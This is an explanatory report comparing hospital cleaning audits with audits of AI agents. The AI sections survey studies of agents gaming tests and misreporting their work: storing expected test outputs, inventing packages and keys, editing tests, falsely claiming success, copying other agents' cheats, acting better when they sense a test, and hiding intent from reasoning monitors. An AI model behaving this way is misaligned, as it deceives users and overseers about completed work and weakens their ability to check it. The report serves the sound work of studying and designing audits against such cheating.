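In Goodman's study, for example, cleaners poured disinfectant onto their cloths from a bottle before the programme, but dipped the cloths in a bucket during it. Goodman and colleagues noticed that marks often survived wiping because the cloth was too dry. Wetter cloths could therefore have raised the score even if cleaners wiped no more surfaces than before. They could also have killed more bacteria, so it is hard to credit the culture results to feedback.

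Extra staff may explain some of the rise in the 27 intensive care units, but it can't explain all of it. Two hospitals hired between two and four more full-time cleaners, and three moved staff around. Most hospitals did neither, and Carling and colleagues reported a similar rise in the 2006 study of three hospitals, where staffing and cleaning time were stable.

The Portuguese study gives the best clue to the size of the feedback effect, because nobody told the cleaners their results in the second phase. About 25 of the 44.5 points gained came in that phase, from the workshop, knowing about the audits, or something else that changed. Extra time doesn't explain the gain, because the average clean fell from 25 minutes to 19 in that phase.

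The last 20 points came when cleaners walked round with the auditor, but that gain can't be credited to feedback alone either. Cleaners now knew that someone would check the room with them in a few minutes, and they may have worked harder for that reason alone. Brois and colleagues accept this, and point out that being watched may be one of the ways feedback works. That is reasonable if the watching continues, but here the auditor left after two months, so nobody knows what the next clean would have scored.

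CLEEN is even less informative about feedback, because cleaners used the extra hours to do work that previously had no dedicated staff. Most of the rise might have happened even if no one had told them their scores. The cleaners heard their results in conversation every two weeks and agreed informal goals for the next audit, while their supervisors and the ward managers got the results by email.

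REACH raises a different doubt, about who did the measuring. Hall, White and colleagues (2020) explain in *Effectiveness of a structured, framework-based approach to implementation* that a small team at each hospital collected the audit data after the researchers had trained its members. The same team was also responsible for implementing the programme, so its members knew when it had started and probably wanted it to work.

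If these auditors were equally generous throughout, both scores would be too high, but the difference between them would be roughly right. A false improvement would require the auditors to become more lenient, or their marks to become more predictable, after the programme began. Knelson's supervisors gave scores 30 points higher than outsiders did, so a bias of that kind could in principle be larger than REACH's rise of 21 or 22 points. There is no direct evidence that this happened. Some hospitals put up posters with messages such as "this week let's focus on taps", which could improve the cleaning of the taps more than the rest of the room.

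Hall and colleagues also rated how closely each hospital followed the package. Three hospitals needed extra help to do the audits correctly. Ten of the 11 had room to improve their auditing and feedback, but only five got noticeably better, so feedback probably doesn't explain most of the improvement across the whole trial.

Feedback may also have taught staff where the marks were. Goodman's auditors put the mark in the same place on an object every time, even after staff had learned about the programme. In Hayden's intensive care unit, however, observers secretly watched the cleaners without using marks. Carling and colleagues report that the share of sites cleaned there rose from 48% to 84% after the hospital began to train staff and enforce its cleaning rules. This is some evidence that staff cleaning only the marked spots is not a general explanation for the improvements.

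A hospital could isolate the effect of feedback by giving every ward the same training, products, hours and secret audits, but showing the results to only half the wards. In CLEEN, auditors checked the wards that hadn't switched yet without showing them the results, but those wards also lacked the training and extra hours. A third group of wards with everything except the results would have shown the effect of feedback alone.

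There is therefore good evidence, from dozens of hospitals and two randomised trials, that a programme containing feedback raises marker scores. How much feedback adds to training and time is largely unknown. Hospitals rarely need to choose between feedback and the other two, because feedback costs little once the auditor has read the marks. None of these studies tested sending out scores instead of hiring more cleaners.

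### Whether patients catch fewer infections

*Impact of environmental hygiene interventions on healthcare-associated infections and patient colonization* (Peters, Schmid and colleagues, 2022) is a review of 26 studies of attempts to reduce infections, or the spread of germs to patients, by improving hygiene in the hospital environment. The attempts included ultraviolet machines, new disinfectants and training. At least one germ became less common in 23 of the studies, but most of the studies were of low quality and only eight had a true control group.

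Three of the 26 studies tested only training, monitoring and feedback, or a similar programme, against *C. difficile*. Two weren't randomised, and both reported significant reductions in infections. In one, infections had already been falling before the programme started, and fell faster afterwards. The third, a randomised trial published by Ray and colleagues in 2017, covered almost 1.7 million patient-days. The rooms became cleaner, but *C. difficile* infections didn't fall, and the amount of contamination in a hospital wasn't associated with its infection rate.

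Ray's trial comes closest to testing whether feedback reduces infections, and neither it nor REACH found an effect on *C. difficile*. The two trials are a good reason to distrust uncontrolled studies of this germ. They are weaker evidence about other germs, because *C. difficile* is unusually hard to kill and patients can carry it into the hospital.

The Boston programme also provides some evidence on other germs. Intensive care patients there had been 40% more likely to pick up MRSA or VRE if the previous occupant of their room carried it. In *Environmental Cleaning Intervention and Risk of Acquiring Multidrug-Resistant Organisms*, Datta and colleagues asked whether the programme had changed that risk. They compared 8,203 patients from 2003–2005 with 9,449 from 2006–2008, Infection Control Today reported. Other things could have changed in the gap of more than a year between the two periods.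 Carling and colleagues cite another analysis of the programme that linked better cleaning to fewer patients picking up MRSA and, to a lesser degree, VRE.

Stamford Hospital's figures look more dramatic, but Parry and colleagues say they can't isolate the effect of cleaning. Over ten years, the hospital's overall infection rate fell by 75%, surgical infections by 55% and *C. difficile* by 70%. In those years it also moved to single rooms, switched disinfectants, bought ultraviolet machines, and ran campaigns on hand hygiene, antibiotics, catheters and surgery.

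That leaves CLEEN as the strongest evidence that better cleaning prevents infections in general. Its one-third reduction in infections is surprisingly large. Peters and colleagues note that hospital infections usually come from bacteria the patient already carries, although patients may have picked up some of those bacteria in the hospital. For cleaner equipment to produce that reduction, dirty equipment would have to play a part in at least a third of all infections. CLEEN took place in one hospital, and its research team overlapped with REACH's, so a repeat by another team would be valuable. Even if the result holds, it shows the effect of 15 more hours of cleaning per ward each week, with feedback as one part of the package.

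### How long the gains last

Scores often fall once attention fades. Carling and colleagues returned to six hospitals that had been in their project for more than two years and found that scores had dropped by 10% to 20% over periods of six to 18 months. If those figures are percentage points, and these hospitals had improved as much as the project's average intensive care unit, the drop would undo about a third to three-fifths of the improvement.

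The drop can be much faster. In *An assessment of high touch object cleaning thoroughness using a fluorescent marker*, Murphy, MacBeth and colleagues (2011) audited 37 rooms in two Queensland hospitals in January, March and May 2011. Staff received their results after each audit but were trained only after the first. The overall score rose from 34% to 53% and then fell to 41%.

| | January | March | May |
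|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 29% | 46% | 21% |
| Hospital B | 38% | 60% | 58% |

Murphy and colleagues conclude that gains won't last without continuing training and feedback, but the table suggests that how well they last also varies by hospital. Both hospitals had the same training and feedback, yet hospital A ended up below its starting score in two months while hospital B kept almost all of its gain. Hospital B's wards had opened only weeks before the study, and its staff were proud of them. Averaging the two hospitals' scores would hide this difference.

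REACH lasted longer. Hall and colleagues estimated with a model that the share of surfaces cleaned would have risen over 40 weeks from 28% to 75% in hospitals whose starting practices were furthest from the package, and from 68% to 90% in those whose practices were closest. The programme was still running at 40 weeks, so these figures show that scores can keep rising for most of a year while the researchers are involved, but not what happened after they left.

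Stamford is the best example of a gain that lasted. Its score was 74.7% in the first year, took four years to reach 90%, and stayed above that for the next six. Specially trained nurses aimed to check 13 surfaces in four rooms on each unit every month. If more than three surfaces failed, the cleaner's supervisor was told and staff cleaned the room again before the next patient moved in. The hospital also paired new cleaners with experienced ones, reassessed everyone each year, and hired more staff when it needed them.

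A programme like this doesn't take many hours. Auditing four rooms a month on each of eight units means 384 rooms a year. If an auditor needs five minutes to mark a room and five to read it, that takes 64 hours a year, plus walking time. Keeping the programme going through changes of management and staff shortages is harder. Scores at Stamford rose after a new head of cleaning arrived in 2014 and dipped slightly during the Covid-19 pandemic.

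In 2009 and 2010, before the ten-year programme, the nurses at Stamford handed the monitoring over to the cleaning department, which then audited its own work. The department reported scores of 90% to 100%, which would have meant that the hospital's earlier gains had lasted, but spot checks found about 50%. Parry and colleagues suspect that staff were hinting at where the marks were, or using their own lamps to find them.

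The later scores of over 90% probably overstate the quality of the cleaning a little, because the nurses used largely the same list of objects for ten years and counted a smeared mark as clean. But the nurses picked the rooms and didn't warn the cleaner, so their scores are more trustworthy than the department's own.

### Showing missed spots during the clean

All of this feedback reaches cleaners after they have finished. Dyed disinfectant wipes let them see and go back to missed spots while they are still cleaning. A device on the lid of the container adds blue dye to ordinary bleach wipes, so the wiped parts of a surface turn blue. The colour fades within minutes.

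For training, the dye has an advantage over marks because it covers everything the cleaner wipes, so dabbing one spot can't make a bed rail look fully blue. But she won't see that she missed an object if she never looks at it, and she could still leave a gap that she has seen. The colour is useful for an audit only if the auditor arrives before it fades.

The Los Angeles hospital that tested these dyed wipes checked the cleaning with fluorescent marks. With ordinary wipes, cleaners missed 12.4% of 1,014 marks in the first six months and 1.7% of 714 in the next six. With dyed wipes, they missed 0.6% of 1,560 marks over nine months.

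The failure rate fell by 95% between the first period and the last, but about nine-tenths of that fall happened before the dye was introduced. A fairer test of the dye is to compare the 1.7% failure rate just before it arrived with the 0.6% rate afterwards, a difference of about one mark in 100. Chance alone would be unlikely to explain this difference if the marks were independent, but marks in the same room seldom are. The cleaners may also simply have continued to improve. The team didn't control for which cleaners worked in each period, and two of its members worked for the dye's maker and held patents on it.

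The hospital was also a poor place to look for a large effect, because its cleaners were already removing 98% of marks. A hospital where cleaners remove only 50% would be a better test, especially if only some wards got the dye. Dyed wipes might help a lot there if cleaners are missing parts of surfaces without noticing, and much less if they are skipping whole objects because they have only ten minutes to clean the room.

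## What audits of AI agents have found

Held-out tests work like the hidden marks in hospital cleaning audits. If an AI agent scores much lower on them than on the visible tests, the visible score overstates how well it did the work.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap on 30 programming tasks, ranging from a program that reads a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). For each task, the agent received a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests, each covering one feature. An average of 93 hidden tests then combined those features, as a real user would. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group some rows, while a hidden test would do both in one query. Agents could learn from the specification that users would combine features. A reference program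 passed every test, so the tasks were possible.

Agents came close to full marks on the visible tests in most settings, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. Weaker models generally had larger gaps, even though their scores on the visible tests were about the same. The gap also grew with the size of the job, and the largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000.

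In one case, the agent plainly cheated on a task to build a compiler, which translates code into instructions a computer can run. It instead stored the expected outputs of the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table, which scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, it had written a real compiler that scored 53% and 43%. The software managing the agent's attempts selected by visible score, so it chose the table.

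Zhao and colleagues found that such deliberate cheating was rare. Far more often, agents built features that worked alone but failed together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't use columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues don't consider this deliberate, yet they call the whole difference a "reward hacking gap". That name is too broad, because an honest program will also score lower on harder tests. Suppose a program handles each feature correctly 95% of the time, and a hidden test passes only if five features all work. If the failures are independent, the expected hidden score is

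$$0.95^5 \approx 77\%$$

The gap would be 18 points without any cheating.

Zhao's team also added tests of combined features to the visible set. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database but rose by 25 points for the compiler, and it barely changed on several other tasks. Some agents could evidently combine the features once a test required it, while others probably couldn't do the work.

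### Telling cheating from honest mistakes

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) tried to separate cheating from honest mistakes on 154 hard programming contest puzzles. They removed a random 30% of each puzzle's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent, which could read and edit the rest. Because the hidden cases were chosen at random, they should be no harder on average than the visible ones, unlike those in *SpecBench*.

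Every solution falls into one of three classes, each with an obvious interpretation that sometimes turned out to be wrong:

| Result | Obvious interpretation | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Passes all tests | Correct solution | Three incomplete shortcuts by Claude Code passed everything |
| Passes the visible tests, fails a hidden one | Reward hacking | 4 of 14 were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case |
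| Fails a visible test | Honest failure | Two solutions by Claude Code contained stored answers but still failed |

A shortcut here means code that works for many inputs without solving the puzzle in general, such as always answering zero when the input is large. Gabor and colleagues consider shortcuts undesirable but don't count them as reward hacking, which makes a large difference to the results. On the 145 puzzles with sound tests, Claude Code stored answers in three runs (2%) and used a shortcut in another 30 (21%). OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI each had one clear case of reward hacking. All three agents ran models from 2025.

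Gabor and colleagues came to prefer AI judges, which are models that read the puzzle and the agent's code and classify the solution. A judge can recognise stored answers even when the code fails the visible tests, and it can spot a shortcut that passes every test. On the sound puzzles, the GPT-5 judge raised one false alarm and had no known misses.

That preference makes more sense for a researcher counting cases of cheating than for someone deciding whether to accept a piece of work. If code with stored answers fails the visible tests, nobody will accept it anyway. The evidence for the judges is also thin, with only 12 confirmed cases. People reviewed few solutions that no automatic method had flagged, so they could have overlooked cheating that every method missed. Contest solutions are also short, and Gabor and colleagues note that other researchers had less success with AI judges on larger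 programs.

### Answers with no traceable source

Many office tasks end in a number or a document, and an auditor who has only the finished file can't tell how the agent produced it. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) looked for that information in the traces of five models. Their tasks came from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks in 11 fields. They could re-grade 97 of its tasks without running the agent again.

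Their method for detecting fabrication has three steps:

1. Use the correct answer, which the agent never saw, to find the values in its output that make up the answer.
2. Search the trace for the source of each value. It may appear in the output of a command the agent ran, in something the agent read, only in text the agent typed itself, or nowhere.
3. Send unclear cases to an AI judge, which also considers whether the task allowed a direct answer. The run counts as gamed only if a majority of three votes agree.

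The researchers separately compared each agent's closing report with the result of the re-grading. The two checks ranked the models differently:

| Model | Answers without traceable work, out of 97 tasks | Confirmed false claims of success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25 | 27 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 38 | 35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 | 40 |

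The two Claude models gave answers without traceable work in about one run in eight, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in half of its runs. The Gemini figure is probably too low, because 28 of its runs received no verdict. These counts include runs that failed the task. Among runs the benchmark recorded as passes, the share ranged from 1 of 22 for Opus 5 to 10 of 21 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Sediqin's team tested the detector by planting correct answers in runs it had already cleared. It caught 36 of the 38 answers that had no source in the trace, but only 2 of the 45 that code run by the agent had written, because those look like the results of a calculation. The true rates of fabrication could therefore be higher.

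This test can't show how often the detector flags an honest run. The best evidence on that is a manual check of all 63 runs flagged for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which upheld every verdict. But even a correct verdict means only that the run contains no trace of the work. The flagged values matched the right answer, which is unlikely to happen often by guessing. Some may have come from calculations in the model's reasoning or from its training data.

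A false claim of success similarly shows that the report was wrong, but not that the agent knew it was. Sonnet 4.6 seldom skipped the work but often misreported the result. In about half of its false claims, it typically said that every check had passed when its own figures fell short. Nearly all of the other models' false claims hid a specific defect, such as a missing file.

Sediqin and colleagues also ran 50 of the tasks five times under each model. Of 84 recorded passes, only 19 had a reproducible grade, traceable answers, no serious false claim and a stable result. The other 65 did not necessarily involve cheating, since re-grading and repeated runs alone ruled out 50 of them, and an agent can honestly pass a hard task on one attempt and fail it on the next. On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, 76 of 180 passes met all four conditions, and the main problem was unstable results. The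 detector flagged only 4.5% to 12.1% of tasks there, partly because many of them ask for working code, which leaves few values to trace.

### Faulty and impossible tasks

Auditors need to separate reward hacking from two problems that can look like it: honest errors, where the agent tries to do the task and gets it wrong, and faulty tasks, where no honest attempt can pass the check. Agents often respond to faulty tasks by reward hacking, so a high rate of cheating may be due as much to the tests as to the agent.

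In *EvilGenie*, Codex stored answers much more often on puzzles with faulty tests. Nine puzzles had tests that rejected some correct solutions or contradicted the puzzle. Codex stored answers on four of those nine, compared with one of the 145 sound puzzles. Claude Code did so on three of the nine and Gemini CLI on two. Nine puzzles are too few to estimate a precise rate.

ImpossibleBench, a benchmark by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, uses tests that deliberately contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass them only by violating the specification or changing the tests. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on ImpossibleBench and a sample of *EvilGenie*. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks, but on at most 2% of the *EvilGenie* sample. How often they cheated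 depended far more on the tasks than on the model.

Cheating rates also depend on the setup, even on the same benchmark. Gabor and colleagues quote a rate of about 0% for GPT-5 on ImpossibleBench's contest puzzles, while a later summary gives 92% on its simple tasks before researchers told the model to stop and report conflicts. The prompts and tools presumably differed. Gabor and colleagues also argue that some of this behaviour may be desirable, since an agent that corrects a wrong test may be doing what its user would want, even though its instructions forbid it.

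That summary comes from *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a project report from Uppsala University on agents that prepare a computer to run somebody else's software. The agent usually has to download other packages that the software depends on. Matter built small projects that each needed a package the agent couldn't legitimately obtain, for example because it was on a company's private server. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a stand-in for the package or changed the tests, so a pass was evidence of fabrication.

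Two existing agent systems, Repo2Run and SetupX, usually fabricated the package, and both mostly recorded the job as a success. When Matter removed components from three real projects but left copies in public sources, SetupX found the real ones each time. In a fourth project, the missing item was a secret key that the agent couldn't find, so it invented a key and changed the test's expected answer to match.

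It is less clear that every stand-in was cheating. Programmers often write temporary replacements for missing packages, and the first experiments did not explicitly forbid this. Matter also counted a run as cheating whenever the tests passed, so it would have counted an agent that openly reported its stand-in. The case for calling stand-ins cheating is much stronger in Matter's later experiments, where agents were told not to write them.

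The main evidence that reward hacking can be very rare comes from the developers of Occamy-1.0, a relatively small model for office work. In *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work*, the Accio Team (2026) audited 4,352 runs and confirmed four cases of reward hacking (about 0.1%), all from repeated runs of one task. The team concluded that the cheating arose mainly from defects in tasks and grading rather than from strategic deception by the model.

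Their audit used automatic detectors, then a review of each run in the context of its task and a second review of anything suspicious. The team confirmed a case only when they could link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation, and classed cases with missing evidence as unknown. They had also restricted the agents' tools and kept grading files out of reach until the agents had finished. The low rate therefore applies to a guarded setup and a strict definition, and the model's own developers measured it. It is compatible with Sediqin's much higher rates because a run can lack traceable work without manipulating the evaluation.

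Even so, the Accio Team's explanation fits the other studies. For example, the team found that some of its generated tasks required the agent to interpret images but gave it no working tool for this. The agent could then earn credit by inventing a plausible description. Repairing or removing such a task takes away that reward, whatever the model's tendencies.

### What instructions change

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni tested whether telling an agent not to cheat stops it when a faulty task makes cheating possible. In each of 89 programming and computer administration tasks, they planted a folder containing the solution and the hidden tests in the agent's workspace. Software recorded every access to the folder. Each of five models did every task under five prompts, ranging from no warning to an explicit ban on reading the folder.

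| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | Don't exploit leaked information | Don't open solutions or tests | Don't read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

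For the first four models together, a general warning cut the rate from 33% to 18%, and a hint about leaked information cut it to 4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the folder more often with either of those warnings than with no warning, and opened it less often only when the prompt described the forbidden files or named the folder. Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because people who set a task rarely know which weakness an agent will find.

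Opening the folder isn't always dishonest. A note with the files explained their purpose but, as printed in the paper, didn't forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the hidden tests, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. A user who knows about a shortcut can act on it. However, the software recorded only access to the planted files, so it would have missed any other way of cheating.

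In the earlier study *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted similar temptations, such as a file with the answer or a bug in the game's code, in 21 text games. Twelve models used at least one in 17% of trials on average, ranging from 8.5% to 28.5%. A model's behaviour with one temptation poorly predicted its behaviour with another. GPT-5.4, for example, never opened the file with the answer but exploited the bug in 28% of trials.

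Cheating became more common as the games got harder. Explicit bans reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. Pressure had surprisingly little effect, and the Claude and Gemini models cheated less when the researchers told them their existence depended on winning.

The study also describes cheating as "addictive", because a model that had cheated once in a series of word games almost always cheated again. That word overstates the evidence. The models remembered earlier games, so one that had found the file with the answer knew where to look next time and could cheat again without any new inclination to do so.

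Matter's experiments suggest why a ban can fail. SetupX fabricated the package in all 16 runs without a rule against stand-ins, and in 15 of 24 runs with one in its prompt. Some agents quoted the rule in their written reasoning, then described the stand-in as a normal part of the setup and built it anyway.

Matter then wrote a simpler agent to test other remedies, using two models and two impossible projects. The table shows how many of 16 runs ended in fabrication.

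| What the agent was given | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| The tool and a general policy against cheating | 16 | 5 |
| The tool and a policy that names stand-ins | 2 | 0 |
| A direct rule to stop and explain | 3 | 0 |
| The direct rule and the tool, with the run ending after a report | 0 | 0 |

Neither model used the reporting tool when it was the only remedy. Rules worked best when they named the forbidden behaviour and the agent also had a way to stop. Under the direct rule alone, for example, 13 of the Qwen runs avoided fabrication but continued to the 60-step limit. Both models completed a possible project in every run, so the remedies didn't make them give up on tasks they could do.

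The best combination didn't work everywhere. In Repo2Run, fabrication stayed at 13 or more of 16 runs until Matter also replaced the original prompt, which emphasised passing the tests, with one that emphasised this less. Fabrication then fell to zero. Each condition had few runs, so chance could explain the differences between the better remedies, but not the drop from 16 to zero.

Larger studies that Matter describes found similar results. On ImpossibleBench, an instruction to stop and report conflicts cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on simple tasks, but only from 66% to 54% on tasks in real software projects. Letting the agent ask for human help reduced the rate on the software-project tasks to 9%. Gomez's study of eight models found that a simple instruction against cheating reduced the rate from 23.6% to 16.9%, and that a detailed policy together with a way to report problems reduced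 it to 5.3%.

### Cheats that spread after rejection

Agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's code, so one agent's cheat can become an example for others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Each programming problem included a faulty test that agents could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. An honest agent could report the test or submit correct code that failed it.

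When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected. Once that record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat made the agents that saw it less likely to cheat, but many still did. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats in the record (34%) still cheated. In another, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. Vaid concludes that rejection offers little protection. That seems too harsh a judgment of the reviewer, since 34% is far below the rate for accepted cheats, though it is still about five times the rate for agents working alone.

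Vaid offers two explanations, and both probably contribute. First, agents may take acceptance as permission. When a sentence was added to the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, cheating among agents with nothing to copy rose from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68. Second, a cheat in the record shows agents a method, even if the cheat was rejected. Similarly, cleaners in Miami who joined the auditors' readings could learn where the powder was, whatever their score.

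Warnings from honest teammates worked better. When one agent posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, cheating fell from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In a separate experiment, it fell from 61 of 80 agents to 12 after one warning and to 2 after a second. But when the record already included a cheat labeled as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label.

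Seeing an accepted cheat also made agents more likely to cheat later. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen one cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one. The figure was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so most of the effect disappeared without the earlier conversation.

In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours, cheating on the first problem grew from 11% to 30% in three rounds. It reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem, so the spread depends heavily on the problem.

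Results also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so Opus 5.5's result may not hold for Anthropic's models in general.

### Newer models and changes in training

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the safety report published with the model), Anthropic states that the model is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has completed a task. According to Anthropic's June card, as quoted by the digital agency Digital Applied (2026), Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its code in 4.6% of tests, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 also made the most false claims of success in Sediqin's results.

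OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Futurum Group's analyst note *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, the card also shows much lower rates of fabricating completed work.

Sediqin and colleagues provide some outside support. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both made fewer confirmed false claims than the versions they replaced, but only the GPT model's drop was too large to be easily explained by chance.

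These improvements are harder to interpret if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, as hospital staff often did under open observation. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse.

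A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can make it look better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In one task with a planted temptation to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark, it cheated in 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence made almost no difference, with rates of 57% and 53%.

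peralice calls the work very tentative, and it concerns one unusual task. Across the whole benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But peralice at first mistook some of its cheating for errors by the grader, because the model had given false accounts of the numbers in its own code.

In an assessment of incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic reports that biased reasoning has decreased across its models over time. It hypothesizes that updated training environments caused the decrease, and offers some evidence for this. But it acknowledges that its checks before release had not revealed how serious the problem was.

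The Accio Team describes one way faulty training tasks can make cheating worse. Developers often choose tasks that the model passes some of the time, since it can learn little from tasks it always passes or always fails. If a task is impossible but the model sometimes passes by cheating, it looks like a useful task of medium difficulty, and training on it rewards the cheating. The team therefore applied the same restrictions and audits when selecting tasks as during training. They didn't compare models trained with and without these precautions, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

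Stricter checks in training can also backfire. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who added a monitor that penalised models for reasoning about cheating. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating but no longer revealed their intent in their written reasoning. In a 2026 study by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, models learned to hide their intent in a similar way even when the training penalised only their final actions.

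This also matters for the new system cards, because OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. If the monitor in the simulation relied on that reasoning, flags could have fallen partly because cheating had become harder to detect.

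## Designing checks an AI agent cannot cheaply pass without doing the task

A check discourages faking only if a fake costs more than it saves. Let $c_f$ be the cost of faking the work, $c_w$ the cost of doing it, $q$ the chance that the auditor catches a fake, and $L$ the loss that follows. Faking pays when

$$c_f + qL < c_w$$

A check most needs to catch the fakes that take the least work, because an agent can gain from them even when it will probably be caught. Suppose an agent has to read 200 contracts, each taking one unit of work, and skips 40 of them. Its work falls from 200 units to 160. If the auditor notices, she sends the whole job back, which adds another 200 units. If $q$ is the probability that she notices, skipping saves work on average as long as $160 + 200q < 200$, or $q$ is below 20%. Inventing the list without opening any contracts takes almost no work, so with the same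 penalty it saves work on average unless she is nearly certain to notice.

### Cost and loss for an AI agent

The rule comes from the economics of crime. In 1968 Gary Becker modelled an offence as a choice in which the offender weighs the gain against the chance and severity of punishment. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies his analysis to language models. Under the paper's definition, an agent has an incentive to do something only when training makes that behaviour more likely, so the inequality doesn't require the agent to think about rewards or mind getting caught.

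Finishing a task takes an agent more steps and computation, but what its training rewarded may have more influence on when it stops. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, gave nine models long programming projects in stages, with two to four hours for each stage. Only 12% of failed stages ran to within five minutes of the limit. For six of the models, the typical failed stage used between 24% and 37% of the allowed time. The agents mostly had time left, so something else made them stop. Perhaps they had learned to finish once the work looked complete.

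The loss differs even more from a cleaner's. A cleaner who fails an audit may work differently tomorrow, but an agent usually starts the next job unchanged unless its developer trains on the result. Without that training, a failed audit affects the agent's behaviour only if the user sends the work back during the same run. Someone who only uses an agent therefore gains little from threatening a larger $L$, and does better to make fakes harder to produce and easier to catch, and to refuse work that fails.

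$L$ includes the reward the agent would have earned by doing the job honestly. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) works out the case where the task is impossible, so the agent has no such reward to lose. Suppose an accepted result earns 10, a detected fake loses 10, and an honest report takes as little effort as a fake one. An honest report earns nothing and a fake earns $10(1-q) - 10q$ on average, so the agent does better by faking unless the auditor catches at least half of all fakes. If the agent also earns 10 for reporting that the task is impossible, any chance of detection makes faking the worse choice.

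After its o3 model made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI tried a version of this remedy on GPT-5, training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review in 48% of the file reviews they hadn't finished. The remedy may still have helped, since the study didn't compare models trained with and without it.

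Larger penalties can also weaken the auditor. In Agarwal's model, the auditor earns $r_{\text{catch}}$ for catching a fake, pays $r_{\text{audit}}$ for each audit and loses $r_{\text{fp}}$ for each false accusation. The two sides are in balance when the share of honest work is

$$\frac{r_{\text{catch}} - r_{\text{audit}}}{r_{\text{catch}} + r_{\text{fp}}}$$

The agent's penalty doesn't appear in this formula. With values of 10, 1 and 2, the share of honest work is 75%. If the developer doubles the gap between the agent's reward and its punishment, half as many audits are enough to keep the balance, so the auditor does half as many and the share stays at 75%. Training may never settle at this balance, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge, so the result is a warning rather than a forecast. A fixed minimum audit rate avoids the problem because the auditor keeps checking even after a long run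 of honest work.

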